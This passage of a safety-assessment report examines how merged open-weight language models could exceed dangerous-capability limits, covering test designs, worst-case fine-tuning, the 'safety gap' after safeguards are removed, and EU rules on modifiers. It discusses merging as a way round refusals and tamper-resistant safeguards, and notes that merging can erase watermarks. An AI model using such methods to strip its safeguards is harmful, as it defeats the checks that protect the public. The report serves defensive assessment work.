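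The assessor can still use the engineers' method to choose rules and mixing weights. Each parent appears in 19 pairs, so it can be merged with each of the five rules three or four times and at each of the nine weights about twice. The assessor can then cover every parent with every rule, every parent with every weight and every rule with every weight by building 190 merges instead of 8,550. The design would miss a danger that appears only with a particular combination of pair, rule and weight.

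Wang and colleagues' results allow a small check on whether testing merges of two parents is enough. They took five specialists based on Llama 3.1 8B, built all 26 possible merges by task arithmetic and ran ten tests, including two that count harmful answers. No merge of three or more parents scored more than 0.9 points above the best pair on any test. With specialists based on a smaller Llama model, the largest difference was 1.8 points. In the TIES results, one merge of three parents has scores far outside the range of its pairs, but they look so much like the smaller model's that they may be a recording error.

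These merges are a favourable case for testing pairs of parents, because their mixing weights always added up to 0.8, so a third parent reduced the shares of the first two. A third parent could add more in merges that apply every parent's changes at full size, or when a dangerous task needs three separate skills. Covering every set of three parents would take 1,140 merges.

### Screening the parents

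An assessor can use the parents' own results to choose which pairs to test more than once. If four parents score high on biology and another five score high on tool use, 20 pairs combine the two strengths. The assessor could build and test each of these with several merging rules and weights, and do the same for pairs that combine a parent strong in biology with one that rarely refuses.

The best partner for a model depends on the task. Wang and colleagues measured how adding one more specialist to a merge changed the merged model's loss in each of nine subjects. Biology, physics and chemistry specialists helped with one another's subjects, and mathematics specialists helped with other areas of mathematics, but specialists from one group slightly harmed performance in the other group's subjects. Merging related parents may therefore be more worrying for hazardous knowledge, while a task with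 several different steps calls for parents with different strengths.

The MERGEvolve experiments by Wang, Guo and colleagues offer weaker evidence that variety helps. Starting from ten different experts gave scores 13.58% higher on average than starting from ten copies of the best one. But ten copies of one model leave nothing to merge, so we can learn little from this comparison about how different the parents should be.

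Pairing the highest-scoring parents can miss the worst merge. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the two most compliant of the five Llama specialists had success rates of 66.9% and 63.4%, and their merge scored 65.0%. The worst merge scored 71.9% and combined the most compliant specialist with the fourth-ranked one, which scored 55.0%. Screening the parents is therefore a reason to test some pairs more thoroughly, but it doesn't justify skipping the rest.

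### Searching for the highest-scoring merge

Sakana AI's evolutionary search used the results of earlier merges to choose the next ones. An assessor can run the same kind of search, scoring each merge on a dangerous-capability test, to find out what a determined person could build.

Akiba and colleagues described each recipe with two numbers per parent. They set the batch size with a standard formula, in which n is how many numbers a recipe contains:

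batch size = 4 + (3 × ln n, rounded down)

For three parents, this gives nine recipes per batch, so 1,000 trials allow about 111 rounds. Twenty parents would need 40 numbers and batches of 15, so the same number of trials would allow about 67 rounds to search a much larger space of recipes.

A search that finds no merge above the limit is only weak evidence that none exists. Adding eight irrelevant parents to Sakana AI's search made the best merge it found worse, although the larger search could in principle have recovered the better merge by giving those parents almost no weight. An assessor with twenty parents would probably do better to run several searches over small groups than one search over all of them.

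The other obstacle is the amount of computation needed to test candidate merges. MERGE³, by Mencattini and colleagues, reduces this from about 4 million to 77,000 TFLOPs (trillions of arithmetic operations) by estimating a merge's full score from a small sample of questions. The table shows the time each search needs on one consumer graphics card and the accuracy of the merge it found on Japanese mathematics problems.

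| Search | Merges tested | Questions per merge | Estimated time | Accuracy of the merge found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI | 1,000 | 1,000 | 62 days | 49% |
| MERGE³ | 175 | 100 | 21 hours | 42% |
| MERGE³ | 175 | 50 | 12 hours 20 minutes | 38% |
| MERGE³ | 175 | 30 | 10 hours 30 minutes | 38% |
| MERGE³ | 175 | 20 | 10 hours 15 minutes | 34% |

The MERGE³ searches used a different second mathematics parent from Sakana AI's, so the comparison isn't exact. But within MERGE³, fewer questions generally led to a worse merge. Going below 50 questions also saved little time, presumably because building and loading each merge takes a few minutes regardless of the number of questions.

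An assessor who runs only the cheap search could therefore underestimate what others will find. Someone who rented 31 of these cards could finish the 62-day search in about two days. For slower tests, such as hands-on cyberattacks, an assessor would probably have to search with quick questions and run the hands-on tasks only on the few merges that score best on them.

### Held-out questions

The highest score in a search is partly due to luck. Suppose 175 merges each have a true success rate of 40% and are tested on 20 independent questions. The best score will probably be about 70%. An assessor who reported that figure would raise a false alarm. The search would also have spent its later rounds near recipes that scored well by luck, and could have missed a more dangerous merge elsewhere.

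AutoMerger seems to have produced a real example. *AutoMerger created the best 7B model on the Open LLM Leaderboard* (Labonne, 2024) describes a SLERP merge that had ranked first for its size for a week. It was one of 156 random merges, and one of its parents was an earlier AutoMerger model that had also ranked near the top. On a second leaderboard, it came only ninth among AutoMerger's models. Labonne, who created AutoMerger, found mathematics and reasoning problems that the model failed. He suspected that it had overfitted the leaderboard, so that its score reflected those particular questions more than general ability.

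The remedy is to choose the merge on one set of questions and report its score on another, with both sets new to the parents. Akiba and colleagues first tried searching for merges using the standard training questions for school mathematics, but the mathematics parents had already trained on them, so the scores were misleading. WMDP is public, so a parent's developer could have trained on it. An assessor needs some private questions to check for this.

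Mencattini and colleagues used another control that an assessor could copy. They ran their search on an Italian model merged with itself, to check that the search wasn't just adapting models to the prompt format. The score fell, which suggests that the gains in their other merges came from the second parent.

### What the merging scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's loss changes with a quantity such as its size. Wang and colleagues fitted one to 10,866 merges of Qwen2.5 models, using specialists in nine subjects and models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion weights:

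average loss = L* + B·N^(−β) + A₀·N^(−γ) / (k + b)

N is the model's size in billions of weights, and k is the number of parents. The other symbols are constants that Wang and colleagues fitted to the data. The first two terms give a floor for the loss, which is lower for larger models. The last term is the extra loss from having few parents, and it shrinks as k grows.

The shape follows from averaging. Each parent's task vector has a part that is typical of all the parents and a part that is peculiar to it. An even merge of k parents keeps the typical part, while the variance of the peculiar parts falls to 1/k of its original size. Because the loss curves upwards around a good model, the remaining variance adds loss of about A/k, where:

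A = ½c² × tr(HΣ)

Here c is the sum of the mixing weights, H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and Σ describes how much the parents' changes vary. The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal entries of the product of H and Σ.

The fitted formula for plain averaging predicts that a 7-billion-weight model's loss on biology text will be 1.09 with one parent, 1.02 with two, 0.97 with five and 0.96 with nine. Across subjects and model sizes, the typical merge achieved 85% of the total improvement with five parents and 90% with six.

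Those percentages partly reflect the pool of only nine specialists. Wang and colleagues also ran a test with 16 specialists. Their figures imply that merging six parents achieved only 54% of the improvement seen in going from two parents to sixteen, and that merging ten achieved 81%. An assessor with a pool of twenty therefore shouldn't assume that merging more than six parents makes no important difference.

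An assessor can still use the law to decide how many parents the sampled merges should have. Wang and colleagues found that measurements at one, two and four parents were enough to predict the rest of the curve up to nine. If the curve for a new pool flattens early, merges with many parents are unlikely to be much better on average, and the assessor can spend more of the budget on merges with fewer.

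The formula predicts the average loss over random sets of parents, so it can't bound a dangerous capability. Wang and colleagues don't claim that task scores follow the same formula, and they leave safety measures to future work. Their HarmBench results for the five Llama specialists show how much individual results can differ from an average.

| Number of parents | Models | Lowest success rate of harmful requests | Average | Highest |
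|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 18.4% | 52.4% | 66.9% |
| 2 | 10 | 13.8% | 49.2% | 71.9% |
| 3 | 10 | 16.6% | 48.0% | 72.5% |
| 4 | 5 | 25.6% | 49.9% | 66.3% |
| 5 | 1 | 57.2% | 57.2% | 57.2% |

Merges of three parents had the lowest average compliance on HarmBench, but one of them was the most compliant model of all. Its 5.6-point lead over the most compliant parent could be partly luck, since it was the highest of 26 merges. The scores are all multiples of 1/320, which suggests 320 requests and a standard error of about 2.5 points. HarmBench also measures willingness to help more than ability. Still, a formula for the average would not have predicted this merge's high score, and it would also miss a merge with unusual skill at a dangerous task.

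### A test plan for twenty parents

The numbers in this example plan are not a recommended standard. Suppose an assessor has twenty fine-tunes of a base model with 7 billion weights, ten days on one consumer graphics card, and a claimed limit of 60% on a test of hazardous knowledge. At the speeds that Mencattini and colleagues measured, the assessor could run 1,000 quick tests of 100 questions each in five days. In the other five, the assessor could run 80 long tests of 1,000 questions each, using none of the questions from the quick tests.

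The assessor first gives the base model and each of the twenty parents one long test, which leaves 59 long tests for merges. The 1,000 quick tests go to four groups of merges.

| Group | Quick tests | How to choose the merges | What it would mean if none exceeded 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 190 | Each pair once, with rules and weights spread evenly | No pair exceeds the limit with the one recipe tested |
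| Random sample | 300 | Draw a number of parents from two to ten, then the parents, rule and weights | Fewer than about 1% of merges drawn this way exceed the limit |
| Screened pairs | 180 | Ten worrying pairs, with 18 more recipes each | None of these pairs exceeds the limit with those recipes |
| Search | 330 | Two searches of 165 recipes, each over three or four parents | A search of this size found nothing above the limit |

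The pairs come first because their results help the assessor choose the screened pairs and the groups to search. The random sample has to stay separate because the 1% figure would no longer hold if the assessor replaced dull draws with more interesting ones.

Any merge that scores above 50% on a quick test becomes a candidate for a long one. A merge with a true score of 60% would miss that threshold only about 3% of the time. If typical merges have a true score of 42%, about 4% of them will pass it by chance. That is roughly 40 in 1,000, fewer than the 59 long tests available. If more than 59 merges pass, the assessor should first retest all those from the random sample, then the highest scorers from the other groups.

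Suppose no merge in the random sample exceeds 60% on retesting, but one from the search scores 65% on the long test. The standard error is about 1.5 points, so luck is an unlikely explanation. This result disproves the claim that no merge exceeds 60%, but not the forecast that at least 99% of randomly drawn merges stay below 60%. The assessor should then run the slower hands-on tests on that merge and, for comparison, on its parents.

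If the highest confirmed score is 56% instead, any true limit must be at least about 56%, but the assessor still doesn't know whether 60% is high enough. A longer search, a different merge rule or another parent could produce a higher score. A twenty-first parent would add 20 pairs to test. The original random sample contains no merges with that parent, so the assessor would also have to draw a new sample from the merges that include it.

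## Using worst-case fine-tuning to set a margin before release

Assessors can't test every possible merge, because each new parent model creates more. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can instead fine-tune the model towards the dangerous capability and treat its score afterwards as an estimate of what later modification could reach. If that estimate also covers merges, nobody has to test them one by one.

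The name "worst-case fine-tuning" is slightly misleading, because the result may not be the worst case. If a developer's fine-tuned model scores 57%, a team with more money or better data might still reach 65%. The developer therefore has to decide how much margin to leave above the measured score.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss study

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to make the larger one as dangerous as possible before the release. The researchers imagined an attacker with skilled engineers and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could collect specialised data but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted to favour whatever led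 to good results.

Wallace and colleagues trained one version, which no longer refused harmful requests, on biology tasks with a web browser. The tasks included finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where the model had been furthest behind human experts. They also included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, so WMDP was no longer a fair test of that version. Wallace and colleagues trained another version on 264 computer-security competition puzzles and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

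The biology version improved substantially on many tests, partly because it had stopped refusing. It scored one point higher than o3, OpenAI's closed model, on one of the four main tests and lower on the other three. On four other tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. It did worse than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory procedures.

Wallace and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It matched or slightly beat the best of them on three of the four main tests and was clearly ahead on the fourth. They didn't fine-tune those models the same way, so the comparison underestimates what the other models could do and probably overstates how much gpt-oss added.

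The cybersecurity training achieved much less. Scores on the professional puzzles rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. In simulated company networks, every model failed every time unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to raise the model's scores, but none added more than four percentage points. They estimated from a fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional puzzles at least once.

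OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which for biology means meaningful help to novices. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded that even the trained versions stayed below "High" in both areas. The findings contributed to the decision to release the models. In the version of their paper published at ICLR 2026, Wallace and colleagues describe the added harm from the release as limited.

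Few developers report such a study. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded language model families released in 2025 and found tests after deliberate tampering only for gpt-oss. Thinking Machines Lab has since reported a worst-case fine-tuning study of its model Inkling, along with tests by four outside organisations, in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

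### How the gap grows with model size

A cheaper kind of study measures only what happens when a model loses its safeguards. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published software for this on behalf of FAR.AI, a research non-profit. It multiplies a model's WMDP accuracy by the share of dangerous requests it answers, and calls the result effective dangerous capability. The safety gap is the difference that removing the safeguards makes:

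safety gap = (accuracy × compliance, without safeguards) − (accuracy × compliance, with safeguards)

The tests covered Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. The gaps in the table are derived from the biology scores reported for Llama, with the same removal method used at every size.

| Llama model | WMDP biology, with / without safeguards | Dangerous requests answered, with / without | Safety gap |
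|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 57% / 57% | 2% / 58% | 32 points |
| 3B | 66% / 67% | 3% / 70% | 45 points |
| 8B | 73% / 73% | 0% / 73% | 53 points |
| 70B | 82% / 82% | 18% / 78% | 49 points |
| 405B | 85% / 85% | 3% / 80% | 65 points |

The gap roughly doubles from the smallest model to the largest, because larger models have more knowledge and complied more often once the safeguards were gone. It dips at 70B because that model already answered 18% of dangerous requests with its safeguards in place. The gap rises similarly in the Qwen models, from 41 points at 7B to about 60 at 32B and 72B. The smallest Qwen model had a negative gap because it already answered 74% of the requests before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning made it worse.

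The product is a rough measure because a model that guessed blindly on every WMDP question would score 25%, which inflates the smaller models' figures. But the table shows that an assessor learns little from testing a large model only with its safeguards on. The product is below 3% for four of the five Llama models.

The safety gap is a reasonable guide to one kind of merge, between a chat model and an uncensored version of itself. When Ma and colleagues built such merges, compliance rose and general knowledge did not change, as in the table. The gap provides no margin for merging with a specialist, because measuring it didn't involve teaching the models anything dangerous. A merged model could also exceed the scores measured without safeguards. Dombrowski and colleagues report that removing safeguards lowered the 8B model's rating on harmless trivia questions from 93% to 70%. Merging can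 sometimes repair that kind of damage.

### Whether fine-tuning results cover merges

Training can move the weights in any direction, whereas a weighted sum of parents can only combine the changes they already contain. This is why simple merges couldn't reproduce the jointly trained activation oracle. Someone with a training budget can also merge first and train afterwards, so in principle training can achieve anything that merging can.

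A single fine-tuning run may fall well short of the worst case. Sakana AI's Japanese mathematics merge, for example, beat every one of its fine-tuned parents. The parents' training runs were small, so this result doesn't show that a merge would beat a model from a fine-tuning study costing millions of dollars. It does show that a fine-tuned model's performance isn't always an upper bound on a merge's.

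The main difficulty is that the combined budgets of everyone who later trains the model can exceed the developer's budget for worst-case fine-tuning. Suppose a developer spends $2 million on a worst-case study and then publishes the model. Over the next year, twenty groups each spend $200,000 training it in a different skill and publish the resulting models. Anyone who merges those twenty models gets some of the benefit of $4 million of training for almost nothing, and the developer's study didn't cover most of those skills.

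Most of the failures that Wallace and colleagues saw in gpt-oss's cybersecurity tests had little to do with hacking. The model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches, and training on security puzzles didn't fix this. Suppose another company later turned gpt-oss into a patient general-purpose agent for office work. That agent might easily pass a cybersecurity assessment because it had no training in attacks. Merged with a security specialist, it might supply the general skills that the specialist lacked. No published experiment appears to have tested such a merge, but it resembles the composite tasks on which merging has worked best.

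Merging can add knowledge in the same way. Wallace and colleagues accept that more pretraining, for instance on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out, might have raised the biology scores further. A later parent with months of extra pretraining in biology would bring knowledge that their study didn't try to add. Filtering the training data may not prevent this. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that filtering worked for protein models but didn't necessarily withstand fine-tuning. Once someone has paid for that fine-tuning and published the weights, others can try merging them without paying for it again.

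At least the later parents have to be compatible, so the developer mostly needs to watch for relatives of its own model.

A developer could also include merges in the worst-case study. A new model has no public fine-tuned versions on release day, so the developer would have to make its own, by fine-tuning one copy on biology, another on long tasks with tools, and so on. It could then sample and search merges of these copies, as an assessor would with public parent models. Wallace and colleagues already had a biology version and a cybersecurity version, which would have been suitable parents for a first attempt.

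### A worked margin

Suppose a developer is about to publish a chat model. It has a test of laboratory troubleshooting with 400 questions, and has decided that it won't publish if later merges could plausibly reach 70%. With refusals out of the way, the model scores 50%. After worst-case fine-tuning, it scores 57%. Each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the developer allows two standard errors, or 5 points, for bad luck in the measurement:

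cautious forecast = best parent's score + assumed gain from merging + 5 points

The best parent could be the chat model itself or a later relative as strong as the worst-case version. The table gives a forecast for each case, using gains over the best parent from experiments described earlier.

| Assumed gain | Where it comes from | Forecast if the best parent scores 50% | Forecast if a later parent scores 57% |
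|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | Assuming merges never beat the best parent | 55% | 62% |
| 2 points | WMDP, Gemma base and chat models | 57% | 64% |
| 7 points | Hard arithmetic with code | 62% | 69% |
| 11 points | Japanese mathematics, standard prompts | 66% | 73% |
| 22 points | Japanese mathematics, original test | 77% | 84% |

The developer publishes in both cases if it assumes that merging adds 7 points, and in neither if it assumes 22. If it assumes 11, the decision depends on whether anyone will later publish a parent as strong as the worst-case version. The test results are the same under all three assumptions, so the decisions differ because of the assumed gain.

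A developer who relies on fine-tuning alone would add the 5 points to the 57% and publish. That amounts to assuming that merges of today's parents gain no more than 7 points over the chat model, and that merges with a later parent at 57% gain nothing.

It isn't clear how to apply the largest published gain from one test to all the others. Sakana AI's merged model scored 52%, while its best parent scored 30%. The developer could describe this gain as adding 22 points, multiplying the odds of success by 2.5, or multiplying the score by 1.73.

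| Best parent's score on the new test | Adding 22 points | Multiplying the odds by 2.5 | Multiplying the score by 1.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 79% | 77% | 99% |
| 5% | 27% | 12% | 9% |

All three descriptions fit the original result perfectly. But for a difficult hands-on task that the parents nearly always fail, one forecast is three times as high as another. The developer can't determine from a single experiment which forecast to use.

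The 22-point gain also comes from one set of parents, prompts and settings, and the same parents gained much less, or nothing, under other prompts and settings. It is not a safe maximum, since the merge in the earlier two-step attack example gained 40 points.

A margin can also be too large. With a 22-point margin, this developer could publish a model only if its worst-case version scored 43% or less. That would block many models because of a result about Japanese school mathematics.

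The developer would do better to measure the gain on relatives of the model. It could choose a harmless task with a similar structure, such as troubleshooting a routine procedure that needs both specialist knowledge and careful use of tools. It would train several pairs of specialists, search for the best merge of each pair and score those merges on new questions. Suppose the gains over the best parent range from −3 to 9 points, with an average of 3. The average gives a forecast of 57 + 3 + 5 = 65%, and the largest gain gives 71%. Someone looking for a dangerous merge would keep the best one, so the developer should use the largest gain and hold the model back. Even then, merging might help more on the dangerous task than it did on the harmless one.

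### What should trigger a reassessment

The same sum gives a score to watch for in new relatives:

trigger score = threshold − assumed gain − 5 points

If the developer had published the model assuming a 7-point gain, the trigger would be 70 − 7 − 5 = 58%. Any relative that scores above 58% could push a merge past the 70% threshold, even if the relative itself is nearly 12 points below it.

Scores on the whole task won't identify every related model that could make a merge dangerous. The office agent imagined above might score poorly on a cybersecurity test and still supply the skills that the other model lacks. A large improvement in a general skill, such as using tools or finishing long tasks, should therefore also prompt new tests, especially if the original study found that the model failed because it lacked that skill.

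Some triggers do not involve new parents. If a real merge scores higher than forecast, the margin was too small, and every decision that used it needs review. A new merge rule could allow larger gains or merges between previously incompatible models. Better elicitation could raise the scores of parents that the developer tested long ago.

The developer needs a fixed threshold as a trigger, as well as a comparison with other open models. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could raise capabilities to the "High" threshold even if no single release is a clear jump. Suppose an open model scores 57% and five relatives follow, each scoring 3 points more than the one before. Each adds little to what was already public, but the fifth scores 72%.

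These events are harder to notice than to list. Casper and colleagues describe 16 unsolved technical problems with open-weight models, several of which directly affect merges. Existing methods for tracing a model's ancestry from its weights were mostly built for models with a single parent, so an assessor can't reliably find all the merges that descend from a given model. Merging can also make a model's watermark, a hidden signature that identifies it, undetectable. Nobody has the infrastructure to evaluate thousands of models at a reasonable cost.

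They also point out that tests of whether safeguards withstand tampering have mostly focused on fine-tuning. Merging is one of the modifications that researchers haven't yet tested as a deliberate attack on tamper-resistant safeguards. No one yet knows in general which kinds of attack an assessor has to try and which are redundant, so a developer can't assume that a thorough fine-tuning study makes testing merges unnecessary.

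### After the weights are out

If a reassessment finds a problem with a closed model, its developer can change the model or stop offering it. Casper and colleagues note that the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month, and no one can recall those copies. A hosting site can remove a model, which makes it harder to find, but existing copies still work.

After publishing a model, a developer can still prevent a dangerous merge with, for example, a new biology specialist by keeping the specialist's weights private. This works only if the developer controls the specialist and nobody else publishes a similar one. Every later fine-tune of a published model therefore needs its own release decision, which should take into account the related models that are already public.

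Staged release gives a developer time to make that decision. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced in November that customers could fine-tune the new model on the company's own computers while its weights stayed private. The company planned to publish the weights a week later, once outside safety tests were complete, and customers could then download their fine-tuned versions too. Before the weights are published, a developer can monitor use and withdraw access, and outsiders can't merge the model because they don't have its weights. A cautious developer could also use the time to build and test merges of its own fine-tunes, although a week is short for hands-on tests.

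Thinking Machines Lab says it has yet to work out what evidence should justify each further step towards open weights and what should halt the process. It plans to publish stop conditions later. For merges, a developer would need to write these conditions before releasing the weights, because afterwards it can at most hold back the next parent, warn the people who run likely targets and help them prepare. For cyberattacks, that help could include giving defenders early access to a capable model so that they can find and fix weaknesses first. Biological threats have no equally quick fix, which is a reason to require a wider margin for them before release.

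## Deciding who must reassess a merge after release

Anyone with a laptop can publish a merge months after the parents' developers have finished testing. Whoever reassesses it needs to know what went into it and needs skilled staff, private test questions and enough computing power. At present, the people who know what went into a merge usually lack these resources, and often nobody has a legal duty to test it. The table's last column describes the EU, whose official guidance explicitly mentions merging.

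| | What they know | What they can do | Duty under EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a parent | Detailed results for its own model, but not the other parents or the recipe | Run specialist tests, though not on every merge | Keep assessing its own model, if it poses "systemic risk" |
| Person who merges | The parents, the recipe and the purpose | Run quick tests | Usually none |
| Hosting site | The parents that uploaders declare, and the number of downloads | Screen, label or remove models | None as the model's provider |
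| Public body | Whatever it finds or asks for | Run its own tests, order changes or a recall, and impose fines | Supervise providers |

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model and puts it on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) identify the provider of an uploaded model as the person who uploads it, not the site that hosts it. If a developer merges versions of its own model, the Commission treats the result as a later stage of the same model, so any duty to assess it continues.

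Someone who modifies another provider's model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a sign of such a change, the Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training.

A merge comes nowhere near this. One of the Commission's example models has 1.54 billion weights and trained on 18 trillion word fragments. Its approximation, 6 operations per weight per fragment, gives:

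6 × 1.54 billion × 18 trillion = 1.7 × 10²³ operations

A third of that is about 5.5 × 10²² operations. Averaging two such models takes one addition and one multiplication per weight, or about 3 × 10⁹ operations, which is about 18 trillion times fewer. Even a search as long as Sakana AI's, at about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, would fall short by a factor of thousands.

The Commission chose the one-third criterion because it expects that much training to change a model significantly. That is reasonable, but a modification with little training can also change a model significantly. Sakana AI's Japanese mathematics merge, for example, far outscored all its parents. The Commission also argues that a model's original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change systemic risk. The provider can't reasonably foresee this for a merge either, because it doesn't know which model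 the other parent will be.

The one-third figure is only an indication, so the European Commission could still decide that a merge with a new dangerous capability meets the underlying test. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives less support for this reading, since it describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional cases, specifically when they pass one third. Neither document is legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would have final authority.

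Becoming a provider wouldn't necessarily oblige anyone to test for dangerous capabilities. Most providers have to document the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For modifiers, these duties cover only the modification, and a merge uses no new data. Free open-source releases are also exempt from much of the documentation. Providers have to evaluate a model and reduce its risks only if it poses systemic risk, meaning that its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

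### Counting the parents' training

In the annex to the guidelines, the European Commission says that when a model is made by merging or averaging weights, the compute used to train those weights counts towards the new model's cumulative total. This is stricter than its rule for distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, because that rule excludes the compute used to train the teacher model.

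The cumulative total helps determine whether a model has systemic risk. It doesn't determine whether the person who merged the parents is a provider, and the annex has no explicit rule for parents that share a base model. Suppose a base model took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and three fine-tunes took another 10²³ each. Counting the base model once gives a total of 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations, while counting it again for each fine-tune gives 1.23 × 10²⁵.

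| How to count a merge of all three | Total | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| Count the base model once | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Count the base model with each parent | 1.23 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

Counting the base model once makes more sense than counting it again for each parent, since its developer trained it only once. Otherwise, people could push a merge over the threshold by adding near-copies of one parent.

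A strict regulator might also count the other parents' fine-tuning as compute used for the modification. If fine-tuning each of them took 2% as much compute as training the original model, a merge would need 17 of them to pass the one-third threshold. One parent with very long additional pretraining in biology could be enough to pass it. But most merges of ordinary fine-tunes would still fall below the threshold, including ones that combine dangerous skills.

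### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, when its powers over general-purpose models took effect. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. On 24 August, the Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

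The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, has postponed separate rules for AI systems in high-risk uses such as recruitment. The one-third criterion seems to be unchanged. The original guidelines are dated 18 July 2025; the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates them to 18 July 2026, probably by mistake.

Enforcement has so far concentrated on large developers. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Commission is unlikely to contact someone who merges small open-weight models at home, and that person may fall outside the rules, which cover only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

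### Comparing behaviour instead of compute

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes measuring how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. The study doesn't discuss merging. It also doesn't set a threshold, which its authors regard as a policy choice, and their views aren't official Commission policy.

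Their preferred method rates the original and modified models in four broad areas of ability, then adds up the differences:

distance = |o₁ − m₁| + |o₂ − m₂| + |o₃ − m₃| + |o₄ − m₄|

Here o is the original model's level in each area and m is the modified model's level. A distance above the threshold would suggest that the modified model is a new model.

A merge has at least two parents, so the assessor would have to compare it with each one. In the made-up example below, the parents have opposite strengths in the first two areas.

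| Model | Levels in the four areas | Distance from A | Distance from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | 4, 2, 3, 3 | – | 4 |
| Parent B | 2, 4, 3, 3 | 4 | – |
| Merge with both strengths | 4, 4, 3, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Merge halfway between them | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Merge with both weaknesses | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 2 |

All three merges are equally far from both parents, but the first is the one that should worry an assessor. Adding up only the increases over either parent would distinguish them, giving totals of 2, 1 and 0. Even then, a profile of four broad areas could miss a narrow gain in virology. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not flag a model that improved at only a few specific tasks.

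Their second method compares the two models' answers question by question. It uses a measure called CAPA, which corrects for agreement by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than two independent models with the same accuracy would show. An assessor can compute the score on a narrow set of questions, such as WMDP's.

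Suppose a parent gets 50 of 100 four-option questions right. A merge keeps all its answers except ten wrong ones, which it corrects, so the models agree on 90% of questions. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 / 3 = 37%, so CAPA is (0.90 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37) = 0.84. If another merge gets ten of the parent's right answers wrong and changes nothing else, CAPA is 0.86. The two values are almost the same, although one merge gained ten points and the other lost ten. CAPA can show that a merge has changed, but the assessor also needs the accuracy scores to know whether it has become more dangerous.

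Either method also needs an assessed baseline. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the regulation think tank CERRE, points out that the rules on modifying high-risk systems rely on comparison with such a baseline, which general-purpose systems usually lack. Some parents of a merge may never have had a safety assessment, and a small distance from such a parent would not be reassuring.

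Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider signs of change that are easier to measure, such as compute, cost, the amount of new data and the size of the change to the weights. They want experiments to show that a sign predicts behaviour before a regulator relies on it. For merges, compute, cost and new data are all close to zero, and the size of the weight change can mislead, because DeepSeek merges with almost identical weights sometimes behaved very differently. Pacchiardi and colleagues also doubt that anyone will soon be able to bound in advance how much fine-tuning will change a model.

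### Relying on a similar model's assessment

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act, comes closest to letting one model's assessment support another's. For each systemic risk, a developer can skip independent outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks are acceptable. The developer has to know the reference model well, and the new model has to meet three conditions:

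1. There is no reason to think it could cause harm in materially different ways.
2. It scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant quick benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error.
3. It has no known differences, for example in its abilities, tendencies or safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk.

A merge could qualify, but not on its parents' scores alone, because the second condition requires tests of the merge itself. A chat model merged with a harmless storytelling model might qualify if the merge showed no more knowledge of pathogens than the original chat model and refused as reliably. The Gemma merges described earlier would have trouble meeting the second condition, because they scored higher than both parents on WMDP, and the third, because their ToxiGen scores fell far below the chat model's.

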